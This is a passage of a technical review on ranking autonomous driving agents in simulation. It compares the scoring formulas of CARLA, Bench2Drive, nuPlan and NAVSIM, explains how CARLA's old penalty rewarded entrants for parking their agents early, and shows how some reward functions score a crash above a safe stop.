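# Ranking autonomous agents in simulation before deployment: scores, scenarios and what the order shows

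## What is ranked and how a simulated test works

Software that drives a car, controls a robot or steers an aircraft away from a collision can injure people if it fails, so developers want to know which of several versions behaves best before the software leaves the laboratory. They commonly run every version through the same simulated situations, score each run and rank the versions by their average scores. Researchers compare published methods in the same way, often on a public leaderboard. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) reports 463 entries from 143 teams in one such competition for self-driving software.

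Each entry in the ranking is an agent under test, a program that receives observations and returns actions. Papers on driving also call it the planner, and they call the vehicle it controls the ego vehicle. How much of the software counts as the agent varies between tests. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* let entrants use up to eight cameras, two laser scanners and four radars, but forbid any use of the simulator's internal data about the scene. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) points out that agents in nuPlan, another driving benchmark, get an accurate map and the true position of every other road user. A high place in nuPlan is therefore evidence about an agent's decisions but not about its ability to detect other road users.

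### Why the comparison starts in simulation

Corso, Moss and colleagues note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that real-world trials can be too dangerous while a system is still in development, and that many systems are too complex for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. Developers can instead treat the software as a black box, put it in a simulated environment and watch what it does. Road trials are also expensive because they need vehicles, safety drivers and permits, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* as hard for most academic groups to obtain.

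For a ranking, repeatability probably matters more than cost or risk. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, note that road tests cannot be reproduced, as well as being costly and risky. If one agent meets a cyclist at a junction and its rival crosses the same junction a minute later and meets nobody, the comparison reflects luck. A simulator can start both agents at the same junction with the same cyclist, but their scenes diverge once one agent brakes and the other does not.

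Serious accidents are also rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, and concluded that developers would need new methods of testing. In simulation, a run can begin three seconds before a child steps into the road. But a test set full of such moments no longer reflects exposure (how often each situation occurs in the intended use), so somebody has to decide how much each one should count.

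### One test from start to finish

For example, a car follows a city bus down a street at 30 km/h, with a taxi eight metres behind the car. A human drives the car, and its sensors record where everyone goes. In the simulated test, an agent takes the driver's place.

Someone must first find a scene and turn it into a scenario by adding rules for how the other road users and conditions develop. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, ran database queries over 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Their query for driving behind a long vehicle returns moments when the ego vehicle is three to ten metres behind something more than eight metres long in its own lane. They ended up with 73 scenario types and checked 100 examples of each by hand. In simulators with invented streets, such as CARLA, designers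 lay out routes and place the scenarios along them.

The simulator then puts the bus, the car and the taxi at their recorded positions and speeds, on a map with lanes and traffic lights. This scene is already partly inferred, because Karnchanachari and colleagues deduced the state of the lights from the traffic. They took a light to be green where vehicles were moving through the junction and red where they were slowing or standing.

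In each round of a run, the agent receives the map and the recent movements of everyone nearby, and returns a trajectory, a list of positions for the next few seconds. A separate program, the controller, converts that list into steering and acceleration and moves the ego vehicle. Karnchanachari and colleagues require a controller partly to stop entrants from cheating, since an agent could otherwise return a trajectory that no real car could follow. The simulator also moves the bus and the taxi, and the new positions of all three vehicles go into the agent's next observation. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with ten rounds a second, so a 15-second run contains 150 rounds.

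Meanwhile, the evaluation code logs events. CARLA's log records each red light the agent ran, with the coordinates, as well as collisions, missed stop signs, failures to give way to emergency vehicles and stretches driven much more slowly than the surrounding traffic. Some events end the run immediately, such as straying more than 30 metres from the route or taking no action for 180 simulated seconds.

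Logging a collision also means deciding who was at fault. Under nuPlan's rules, the agent is at fault if its vehicle hits something stationary or something ahead of it, or collides with a vehicle in the next lane while changing lanes, but not if another vehicle hits it from behind. So if the agent brakes hard behind the bus and the taxi runs into it, the collision is not recorded as the agent's fault.

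After the run, a fixed formula turns the log into a score. The evaluator repeats the procedure for every scenario, averages the scores and sorts the agents by the result. The summary metric is the full method for turning the events of many runs into one number per agent. nuPlan and CARLA take a plain arithmetic mean over their scenarios or routes. Benchmarks can also handle software crashes differently. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave a run a zero when the agent drove somewhere that made the simulator crash, whereas CARLA's leaderboard software can repeat a route after a software crash.

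### The ranking in symbols

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, give a notation that fits this procedure. Write π for the agent, τ for the full record of one run and G(τ) for the value of that run. The agent's performance is then

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

J(π) is the expected value of G when the starting scene comes from a distribution D and the world develops according to transition probabilities T while π acts in it. Agent A ranks above agent B if J(A) is greater than J(B). Nobody can observe J directly, so a leaderboard shows the mean of G over the test runs. If those runs are a fair sample from D, the mean is an unbiased estimate of J, which means it is correct on average but off by some amount in any particular test. Most benchmarks use a fixed list of scenarios, which in effect makes D that list, with equal weight on every entry.

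In this formula, only π belongs to the agent. The testers choose the scoring formula G, the simulator T (including its physics and the behaviour of its other road users) and the mix of scenarios D. Changing any of these can change the order of the agents, even if no agent's code changes. Knox and colleagues note that different definitions of the metric typically produce different rankings.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of D. Suppose agent A averages 0.9 when following traffic and 0.5 when turning left, while agent B averages 0.7 and 0.8. If four in five scenarios involve following traffic and the rest are left turns, A wins by 0.82 to 0.72. If half are left turns, B wins by 0.75 to 0.70. This change in order, caused by a change in the test, is called a rank reversal. Each ranking is correct for its own mix of scenarios, so readers need to know the mix to interpret the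 ranking.

Scoring agents by an expectation is a choice. An agent that drives very well in nearly every run but does something terrible once in a thousand can have a higher J than one that is consistently mediocre, depending on how far G drops in the terrible run.

### Open loop, closed loop and the other traffic

In the simulated runs described so far, the agent's actions take effect, but in many tests they do not. In the street example, suppose the agent plans to leave a little more room than the human driver did, following the bus at 27 km/h instead of 30.

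In an open-loop test, the evaluator scores the agent's plan, but the agent's actions don't change what it observes next. The evaluator compares the plan with what the human driver did, or checks it for collisions over a few seconds, and then discards it. The next observation comes from the recording, in which the car is exactly where the human drove it. If each plan drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb, the drift never adds up, because every new observation puts the car back on the human's line. Open-loop tests therefore cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them, which is why Yang and colleagues treat open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators. The tests are practical because they work on real sensor recordings and evaluators can score thousands of moments in parallel.

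In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the plan. After five seconds at 27 km/h, the car is about four metres behind where the human driver was, and the agent has to plan again from there. A drift towards the kerb carries over into the next observation, and the car ends up on the pavement unless the agent corrects it.

With recorded traffic, the taxi repeats its original path whatever the ego vehicle does. It was eight metres behind and is now closing at 3 km/h, so after just under ten seconds it hits the ego vehicle from behind, which no ordinary taxi driver would do. *TreeIRL* (2025) gives this kind of improbable rear-end collision as an example of what replayed traffic can produce when the ego vehicle is slightly slower than the original. Researchers still use recordings because every replayed vehicle moves as a person really drove it, at least until the agent departs too far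 from the original drive.

With reactive traffic, a model controls the taxi and slows it down as the gap ahead shrinks. This is usually the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap to whatever is in front. Reactive traffic rarely includes every road user, however. In nuPlan's reactive mode, only vehicles respond. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recordings, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model. A pedestrian who crosses between the bus and the car will walk at the recorded pace even if the car is now in the way.

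Whether the agent can revise its plan during a test and whether other vehicles react to it are separate settings. An agent can drive in a closed loop, revising its plan as it goes, among vehicles that ignore it. A test can also let the vehicles respond to a plan that the agent cannot revise, as the newer version of NAVSIM does.

### Four driving benchmarks

The CARLA Leaderboard runs on CARLA, a simulator that draws its towns with computer graphics, as a video game does. Agents follow long, set routes through traffic scenarios in varied weather and light. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) gives an average length of 12.4 km for the 20 official validation routes, while Jia and colleagues give 7 to 10 km for the official evaluation routes. The main result is the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. The CARLA team changed that penalty with version 2.1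 in March 2025 and advises against comparing scores from before and after the change.

Bench2Drive, which Jia and colleagues built on the same simulator, splits the driving into 220 routes of about 150 metres. Each route contains a single scenario, and there are five routes for each of 44 scenario types. The benchmark reports the driving score and the success rate, which is the share of routes finished without an infraction that counts. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also lists efficiency and comfort among the benchmark's measures. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) observes that agents have seen the test towns during training.

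nuPlan reconstructs recorded city traffic as boxes moving on a map, without camera images, in runs of 15 seconds. It reports three scores: one for open-loop tests, one for closed-loop tests with recorded traffic and one for closed-loop tests with reactive traffic.

NAVSIM gives the agent real camera and laser-scanner recordings from the same driving data. The agent plans once, for the next four seconds, and the simulator carries out that plan among replayed traffic. NAVSIM then computes the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort.

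Closing the loop with real images is hard because no camera recorded the view from the places where the agent's own driving would have taken it. Version 2 of NAVSIM partly solves this with what Cao and colleagues call pseudo-simulation. Before any agent takes the test, they render artificial camera views from positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds, spaced half a metre apart sideways and five metres apart along the road. The agent plans a further four seconds from each view, and the results from views closest to where its first plan ended count most. *CodeWAM* (2026) describes the purpose of the harder test set, navhard, as testing recovery from states that the planner is likely to encounter. In this version, other vehicles respond to the ego vehicle, and the test produces an extended score, EPDMS.

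Published labels for these benchmarks conflict. Peng and colleagues list NAVSIM as closed-loop, but Yang and colleagues class its first version as open-loop. The open-loop label fits the definitions, because the agent plans once and never observes the result, however much simulation goes into the scoring. Peng and colleagues also list Bench2Drive as lacking reactive traffic, while Yang and colleagues describe its traffic as reactive. The second description is more plausible, since Bench2Drive runs on CARLA, which Peng and colleagues themselves mark as reactive.

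## How a drive becomes a score, and why agents gained by stopping early

The benchmarks described so far log much the same events: collisions, broken traffic rules and distance covered. But their formulas weight them very differently. Under the formula CARLA used until March 2025, a typical agent scored higher by parking after about a kilometre than by driving the rest of a ten-kilometre route. The leading entrants in CARLA's public competition appear to have noticed this.

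### CARLA's driving score

CARLA scores each route separately:

driving score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route that the agent completed. P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the agent breaks rules. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the leaderboard differ in how they compute P. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplies P by a coefficient p. With n₁ infractions of one type, n₂ of another and so on,

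P = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × ...

In version 2.1, CARLA gives each type a coefficient c instead and computes

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + ...)

| Infraction | p (version 2.0) | c (version 2.1) | P after one infraction, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
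| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Stuck in a scenario for four minutes | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving much slower than traffic (maximum penalty) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount in both versions, but repeated infractions lower it much more under version 2.0. Ten collisions with vehicles leave 0.6% of the score under version 2.0 and 12.5% under version 2.1.

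The change can also reverse the order of two agents that make only one or two mistakes each. Suppose two agents finish the route, but one hits a pedestrian and the other runs two red lights. The agent that hit the pedestrian ranks higher under version 2.0, by 50 points to 49, but lower under version 2.1, by 50 to 56. CARLA lists the infractions in order of severity but does not derive the coefficients from accident data, so neither ranking is well supported.

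Off-road driving has no coefficient. Instead, CARLA subtracts the off-road share of the route from P, which roughly cancels the progress made there. Events that end a run, such as taking no action for too long, don't reduce P, so the agent loses only the credit for the distance it has not yet driven. Even the penalty for slow driving has little effect on an agent that parks early, because CARLA applies it each time the agent completes a quarter of the route.

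### Pass or fail on Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive's success rate ignores how serious an infraction was. As *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* defines it,

success rate = routes with a driving score of 100 / all routes

A missed stop sign and a collision with a pedestrian both count as one failure.

The two measures can differ widely. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports a driving score of 95.2 and a success rate of 86.8% for its agent, TransFuser v6. It attributes the gap to infractions near the end of short routes, which have little effect because the agent has already made most of its progress. That is true of a run that ends just before the finish, but not of an ordinary collision, because P multiplies the score for the whole route wherever the collision happens. Partial credit is a simpler explanation. The failed routes, 13.2% of the total, lowered the average by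 4.8 points, so a failed route still earned about 64 points on average, roughly what remains after one collision with a vehicle.

Nguyen and colleagues also scored two expert drivers, rule-based programs that read the simulator's internal data and generate training examples for other agents. The older one, PDM-Lite, has a driving score of 97.0 and a success rate of 92.3%, while their own expert has a driving score of 96.8 and a success rate of 96.6%. PDM-Lite's driving score is slightly higher, although it fails more than twice as often. If both figures follow the definitions above, the new expert must have averaged only about six points on the few drives it failed. A developer who cares how often the car gets something wrong would choose the new expert for its success rate.

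### The gated scores of nuPlan and NAVSIM

NAVSIM's PDMS combines five subscores:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define them as follows:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the agent causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the vehicle leaves the lanes, junctions and parking areas, and 1 otherwise.
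- EP (ego progress) is the agent's progress along the route divided by an estimate of the most progress it could safely have made, with a maximum of 1. The estimate comes from trying out candidate trajectories from PDM-Closed, the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the vehicle, carrying on at its current speed and heading, would never hit anything within 0.9 seconds. If there is a moment when it would, TTC is 0.
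- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within limits set from human driving, and 0 otherwise.

NC and DAC are gates that set the whole score to zero or cut it sharply when the agent breaks a rule, so progress can't make up for putting a wheel on the pavement. The other three subscores trade off against each other. A car that starts at rest and never moves gets no points for progress, but under the formula it can still score 7/12, or 58 out of 100, for staying clear of everything and riding smoothly.

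nuPlan's closed-loop score has a very similar form. Dauner and colleagues took their comfort limits from it, and nuPlan also has a check for driving into oncoming traffic, which PDMS omits. It also covers a full 15-second run, against four seconds for PDMS.

PDMS also leaves out traffic lights. The NAVSIM team tried to include them, but the labels in the data were so unreliable that the human drivers often appeared to run red lights. An agent can therefore run a red light without losing points, provided it doesn't come too close to anyone.

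The extended score, EPDMS, covers some of these gaps. *Driving on Registers* (2026) gives the general form of both scores as a product of penalties for broken rules, multiplied by a weighted average of driving-quality subscores. EPDMS adds two rules, which are to drive in the correct direction and to obey traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping to the average and replaces the single comfort check with two. History comfort takes the car's recent motion into account, and extended comfort compares plans made at successive moments.

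The comfort subscore needed changing because it barely separated the agents. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects PDMS results for 15 methods, and every comfort score is between 99.8 and 100. A sixth of the formula's weight therefore barely affects the ranking. In the EPDMS results, extended comfort ranges from 70.9 to 87.2. The new subscores also change how particular agents compare. With the same type of image network, the planner DriveSuprim leads ARTEMIS by 89.9 to 87.0 on PDMS, but both get 83.1 on EPDMS.

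Planners also have little room left to improve on PDMS. Li and colleagues report a score of 92.8 on the standard test set, where human drivers score 94.5 according to Nguyen and colleagues. EPDMS on harder scenes leaves more room. OpenDriveLab lists a winning score of 53.06 for the ICCV round of the 2025 NAVSIM challenge. Some planners are now trained directly on these subscores, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

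### One street, four verdicts

Suppose a car drives 150 metres down a street and does everything well except for running a red light at an empty junction. The drive scores 70 points under CARLA version 2.0 and 71.4 under version 2.1. It counts as a failure in Bench2Drive's success rate. It scores 100 under PDMS but zero under EPDMS, because of the traffic-light gate in EPDMS.

Three other cars drive down the same street. One clips a traffic cone and carries on. Another heads straight for a parked van and steers away so late that it is briefly less than 0.9 seconds from hitting the van. The third drives over the pavement for three metres at a corner. For simplicity, we assume that all three finish with full marks for progress and comfort, and that each car's mistake falls within the four seconds that NAVSIM scores.

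| Mistake | CARLA 2.0 | CARLA 2.1 | Bench2Drive | PDMS × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a red light | 70 | 71.4 | fail | 100 |
| Clips a cone | 65 | 62.5 | fail | 29 |
| Steers late round a van | 100 | 100 | pass | 58 |
| Drives over the pavement | 98 | 98 | fail | 0 |

The car on the pavement is second under CARLA's formulas and last under PDMS. The car that ran the red light is third under CARLA and first under PDMS. nuPlan's score would probably treat the cone, the van and the pavement much as PDMS does. So the best planner on NAVSIM and the best planner on CARLA can have quite different faults, even apart from the differences between the simulators.

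### Why stopping paid

Under CARLA's version 2.0 formula, driving further raises R steadily, but each infraction removes a fixed fraction of the score so far. An agent that hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route has 10 × 0.6 = 6 points after the first tenth, 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 after the second, and 30 × 0.216 = 6.5 after the third. If it drives the whole route, it ends with 0.6. It scores highest by parking after a fifth of the route and waiting for the simulator to end the run.

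*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* works this out in general. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres and x the share of it that the agent drives. Let I be the factor by which infractions multiply the score per kilometre, computed by dividing each infraction count by the distance driven before raising its coefficient to that power. If infractions come at a steady rate, P is I^(xL) after xL kilometres, and the expected driving score is

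S(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL)

Differentiating gives

S′(x) = 100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL · ln I)

Since I is less than 1, ln I is negative. The expression in brackets starts at 1 and falls as the car drives on, reaching zero at

x = −1 / (L · ln I)

The expected score rises with each extra metre up to this maximum and falls after it. If the formula gives an x above 1, the route ends before the maximum, so the agent should finish the route.

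The Tübingen team estimated I = 0.43 for their own agent and L = 10.295 km. The natural logarithm of 0.43 is −0.844, so x = 1 / (10.295 × 0.844) = 0.115. The agent should therefore stop after 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 km, for an expected score of 4.2 points. Its expected score for driving the whole route is less than 0.02. The validation routes are longer than this L, averaging 12.4 km, but the best stopping distance, −1/ln I, doesn't depend on L.

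On a route of 10.295 km, stopping early raises the expected score whenever I is below 0.907. That threshold corresponds to about one collision every five kilometres if all the infractions are collisions with vehicles. On a route of any length, stopping early helps when the agent would average more than about two such collisions over the full distance. An agent on a 150-metre Bench2Drive route would have to hit 13 vehicles per kilometre before stopping early helped.

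The derivation replaces a random number of infractions with its average, which slightly overstates the expected penalty. If the infractions are all collisions with vehicles, occurring at random at the same average rate, the best stopping distance rises from 1.18 km to about 1.5 km. The team set their agent's target speed to zero after 1.5 km, but they said they did so because I and L were only estimates.

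Route length affects the scores even of agents that never deliberately stop early. *BLUE* (2026) notes that the driving score becomes more sensitive to infractions as routes get longer. It uses the multiplied penalties on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres. Nguyen and colleagues list results in which HiP-AD beats SimLingo by 86.8 to 85.1 on Bench2Drive but loses by 7 to 22 on Longest6 v2. The formula is only part of the reason for this reversal, since HiP-AD also completed less of the longer routes and had training data tailored to Bench2Drive.

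### What happened on the test routes

The Tübingen team tried early stopping with their agent TransFuser++, which drives using camera and laser-scanner data. They ran it on CARLA's 20 validation routes in the simulated town Town13, with and without the rule that made it park. They also compared a version trained without data from Town13 with one whose training included it. Each row below is the mean of three evaluations, and the last column shows the team's own alternative to the driving score.

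| TransFuser++ | Route completed (%) | P | Driving score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town13 withheld, drives on | 50.20 | 0.10 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| Town13 withheld, stops early | 10.91 | 0.34 | 3.73 | 1.30 |
| Trained on all towns, drives on | 68.53 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| Trained on all towns, stops early | 11.47 | 0.43 | 5.10 | 2.27 |

Stopping early more than tripled the score of the agent that had never seen the town, from 1.08 to 3.73, but did not make it drive any better. It also raised the score of the agent trained on all towns more than fivefold.

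Without early stopping, the agent trained in Town13 got a lower driving score than the other agent, 0.96 against 1.08, even though it drove about a third further. The extra distance gave it more opportunities to commit infractions.

The first row also shows that the driving score can't be calculated from the two averages beside it. Completing half the route with an average penalty of 0.10 would give about 5 points, but the score was 1.08. CARLA multiplies R by P on each route before averaging, and this agent had usually collected many infractions on the routes where it got far.

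PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert, completed 92.35% of the same routes and scored 40.20, so under this formula a driver could score higher by finishing if it made few enough mistakes. No camera-driven agent came close to making so few.

On the official test server, whose routes are secret, the evidence is less direct. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* lists five results from there and concludes that all the good entries used some form of early stopping, deliberately or otherwise. The highest route completion was 18.1%, by CarLLaVA, which won the 2024 challenge with a score of 6.9 out of 100. Low completion alone doesn't establish early stopping, because an agent can also get stuck. But TransFuser++ completed only about 11% on the server, compared with half the distance in an unfamiliar town when it wasn't stopped early. The penalties are also consistent with early stopping. At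 the best stopping point P should be 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the agent's infraction rate, and the five entries had average penalties between 0.31 and 0.50.

A later result gives an idea of how much the parking rule helped. TransFuser++ with the rule scored 3.73 on the Town13 routes, while its successor, TransFuser v6, scored 3.52, even though Nguyen and colleagues had put considerable effort into redesigning the training data and the network. TransFuser v6 was trained without Town13 and completed 39.7% of the distance.

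### Counting infractions per kilometre

The Tübingen team proposed replacing P with the per-kilometre factor I:

normalised driving score = R × I

With a steady infraction rate, I stays the same however far the car goes, so the expected score is 100 · x · I. It rises linearly with distance and peaks at the end of the route. To keep scores in a range similar to the old one, the team also multiplied every coefficient by 0.2, so one vehicle collision per kilometre cuts the score to 12% instead of 60%.

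This reverses the results above, and both agents now score higher if they keep driving than if they park. The agent trained without Town13 gets 2.12 for driving on and 1.30 for parking, and the agent trained on all towns gets 4.94 and 2.27. As expected, training in the test town now raises the score of an agent that keeps driving. TransFuser v6 gets 4.04, about three times the score of its predecessor with the parking rule.

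Dividing by distance works badly on short routes. One collision in 150 metres is a rate of 6.7 per kilometre, which gives a factor of 0.03 even with the original coefficient of 0.6. *PlanT 2.0* therefore reports the normalised score on the long validation routes and keeps the ordinary driving score for Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2.

### CARLA's repair

CARLA kept the same routes and scenarios in version 2.1. The organisers wrote that participants had found they could score well by ending the simulation partway along the route. They thought this went against the spirit of the competition, because entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software. They attributed the advantage to the "exponential nature" of the infraction score and said they had made the score linear.

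The term "linear" fits only the sum inside the formula, 1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + ..., which grows linearly with the number of infractions. P is one divided by that sum, so successive collisions with vehicles lower it from 1 to 0.59, 0.42 and 0.32, in ever smaller steps. If P itself fell linearly, by 0.7 for each collision, it would reach zero at the second, and agents would have an even stronger reason to park after the first.

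To see what the new formula does to early stopping, let k be the total of the coefficients that an agent collects per kilometre. Using averages as before, the expected score is

S(x) = 100x / (1 + kLx)

and its derivative is

S′(x) = 100 / (1 + kLx)²

The derivative is positive for every x, so driving on always raises the expected score. It shrinks as kLx grows, so each further kilometre adds less than the one before. This result doesn't depend on using averages. If the only infractions are pedestrian collisions, which occur at random with an average of m per full route, the exact expected score is 100 · (1 − e^(−mx)) / m, which also rises throughout the route.

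The next table applies the three formulas to an agent with the Tübingen team's I and L, assuming all its infractions are collisions with vehicles. This gives 1.65 collisions per kilometre and a k of 1.16. The normalised score uses the original coefficients, without the factor of 0.2.

| Share of route driven | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
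| 25% | 2.8 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 7.2 | 21.5 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 7.7 | 43.0 |

Under version 2.1, this agent gains only roughly half a point by finishing the second half of the route, about five kilometres of city driving. The same agent submitted twice to the old leaderboard could get scores more than a point apart, so an entrant might not notice the gain. The normalised score gives a much stronger incentive to finish.

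The result also depends on infractions coming at a steady rate. Suppose an agent has driven the first half of a route without a fault and expects five collisions with vehicles in the second half, perhaps because the route leaves a motorway for a crowded town centre. It scores 50 if it parks at the halfway point, but only about 22 (100 / 4.5) if it finishes the route with the five collisions. Version 2.1 therefore removes the reward for parking at a fixed distance, but an agent that could recognise a difficult stretch ahead would still score higher by stopping before it. CARLA spreads around 100 scenarios along each long validation route, which should make such opportunities uncommon.

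The smaller steps also weaken the penalty for repeated collisions. The tenth collision with a vehicle removes 9% of the remaining score under version 2.1, compared with 40% under version 2.0, the same share as the first. An agent that has already driven badly on a route therefore loses little by colliding again, which matters when it can get past a blockage only by touching something.

### Scores since the change

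The official leaderboard has provided few results under the new formula. CARLA did not hold its driving challenge in 2025 and encouraged researchers to run the leaderboard software on their own machines. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) describe the official test server as inactive and use the Town13 routes instead.

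Koran and colleagues measured TransFuser++ at 4.44 under version 2.1, without early stopping. The Tübingen team had measured it at 1.08 on the same routes under version 2.0. The change in formula probably accounts for most of the rise, since the agent completed less of the distance in the later test (39% against 50%). Koran and colleagues then added a module that estimates the risk of an imminent collision from video and fine-tuned the agent with it, which raised the score to 5.07.

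Koran and colleagues also trained a version from scratch with the same module. It completed more of the route than the fine-tuned version (46.4% against 41.9%) and had slightly fewer collisions per kilometre, but it scored only 4.88. They attribute the low score to infractions other than collisions. The formula may also have contributed, because version 2.1 still counts infractions per route rather than per kilometre, so a car that drives further is penalised for more of them.

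Other researchers have not settled on one formula. *Safety2Drive* (2025) adopted the version 2.1 penalty, while Nguyen and colleagues kept the multiplied penalties and added the normalised score for Town13. *TaCarla* (2026) still uses the original version 2.0 metrics, on randomly selected routes in Town13. It reports 17.18 for TransFuser, the forerunner of the agent that scored 1.08 in the same town under the same formula. An older agent is unlikely to drive that much better, so the difference probably comes from the routes. Readers need to know both the formula and the routes to interpret a driving score from Town13.

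Several papers report normalised scores, which show that agents have improved but remain far below the expert, PDM-Lite, which scored 61.55 and 58.50 in two evaluations. Without training in Town13, TransFuser++ scored 2.12 in 2024 and TransFuser v6 now scores 4.04. *PlanT 2.0*, which receives the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images, scores 13.4 without training in the town and 28.6 with it.

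## Scores that prefer a collision to a correct stop

CARLA's driving score treats an agent that correctly stops because two parked cars have closed the road the same as one that drives badly by parking halfway to protect its score. Both keep their points for the distance covered and earn no more. If the agent at the closed road scrapes past the parked cars instead, it loses points for the collision but gains points for the rest of the route, and it often ends up with a higher score than if it had stopped.

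### Two tests for any score

Knox and colleagues devised two tests that expose this kind of fault and applied them to reward functions from reinforcement learning. A reward function is a formula that awards points at each step, and the agent learns from those points by trial and error. The points for a drive add up to its value, G(τ), so a reward function also ranks drives.

The parked-car test uses two drives that people can easily rank and checks whether a reward function ranks them the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Knox and colleagues presumed that any reasonable set of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions they could check, all from papers published from 2017 to 2020, seven gave the crash the higher value.

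It is easy to accidentally write a formula that scores a collision above a correct stop. Suppose it awards one point per metre and deducts 100 for a collision. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 400 and a car that stays parked scores 0. A deduction of 600 would put the two in the right order, at −100 and 0, but very risky driving could still score higher on average than staying parked.

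The indifference test measures how much. It adds a third drive, which reaches the destination safely, and looks for the probability of success p at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With the deduction of 600, this gives 0 = 1000p − 100(1 − p), so p is 1/11. The formula favours driving even if the car crashes on ten trips out of eleven. Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance:

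kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-route that the crashing car covers. In the example, the result is 0.6 km, so any car that drives more than 0.6 km between crashes scores better than a parked one.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives between collisions by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favoured driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The teenager's figure is a rough estimate, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, but neither point explains much of a gap that large.

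One reason to keep collision penalties small is that an agent crashes constantly while learning, so a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start from an agent that already drives acceptably, or raise the penalty gradually during training. This reason is even weaker for a leaderboard, which compares agents that have finished training.

### How current scores do

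The next table applies both tests to the scores that benchmarks use now. Its values are calculated from the published formulas, not measured in an experiment. The crashing car hits a pedestrian halfway along its route and stops there. The last column assumes that a drive without a crash earns the maximum score.

| Score | Parked car | Car that hits a pedestrian | Crash risk at which driving and parking tie |
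|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving score, version 2.1 | 0 | 25 | none |
| Bench2Drive success rate | fail | fail | 100% |
| nuPlan, closed loop | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| PDMS × 100 | 58 | 0 | 42% |

CARLA's driving score fails the parked-car test. The parked car has completed none of its route, so it gets 0. The other car gets 50 points for distance, and CARLA halves that to 25 because it hit one pedestrian. The penalty factor never reaches zero, so a car that has moved at all outscores a parked one however many people it hits. The last column therefore has no figure for CARLA.

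nuPlan puts the two cars level. Karnchanachari and colleagues set the score to zero for an at-fault collision with a person or vehicle, but they also set it to zero when the agent makes too little progress compared with the human driver. Bench2Drive's success rate has the same effect, since neither car finishes its route.

PDMS meets the minimum requirement of scoring the crash below the parked car. The collision gate gives the crash 0, and the parked car keeps about 58 if its progress counts as zero. But an agent that causes a collision in five scenes out of twelve and drives perfectly in the other seven also scores 58. At 30 km/h, a four-second scene covers 33 metres, and Knox and colleagues' conversion gives one collision every 63 metres. An agent with that score would go further between collisions in ordinary traffic, because NAVSIM favours difficult scenes.

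A benchmark can sensibly give a parked car no points, because otherwise an entrant could score by submitting a program that never moves. Giving little credit for staying still does more harm once the car has set off and meets something it can't safely pass.

### A blocked road halfway along the route

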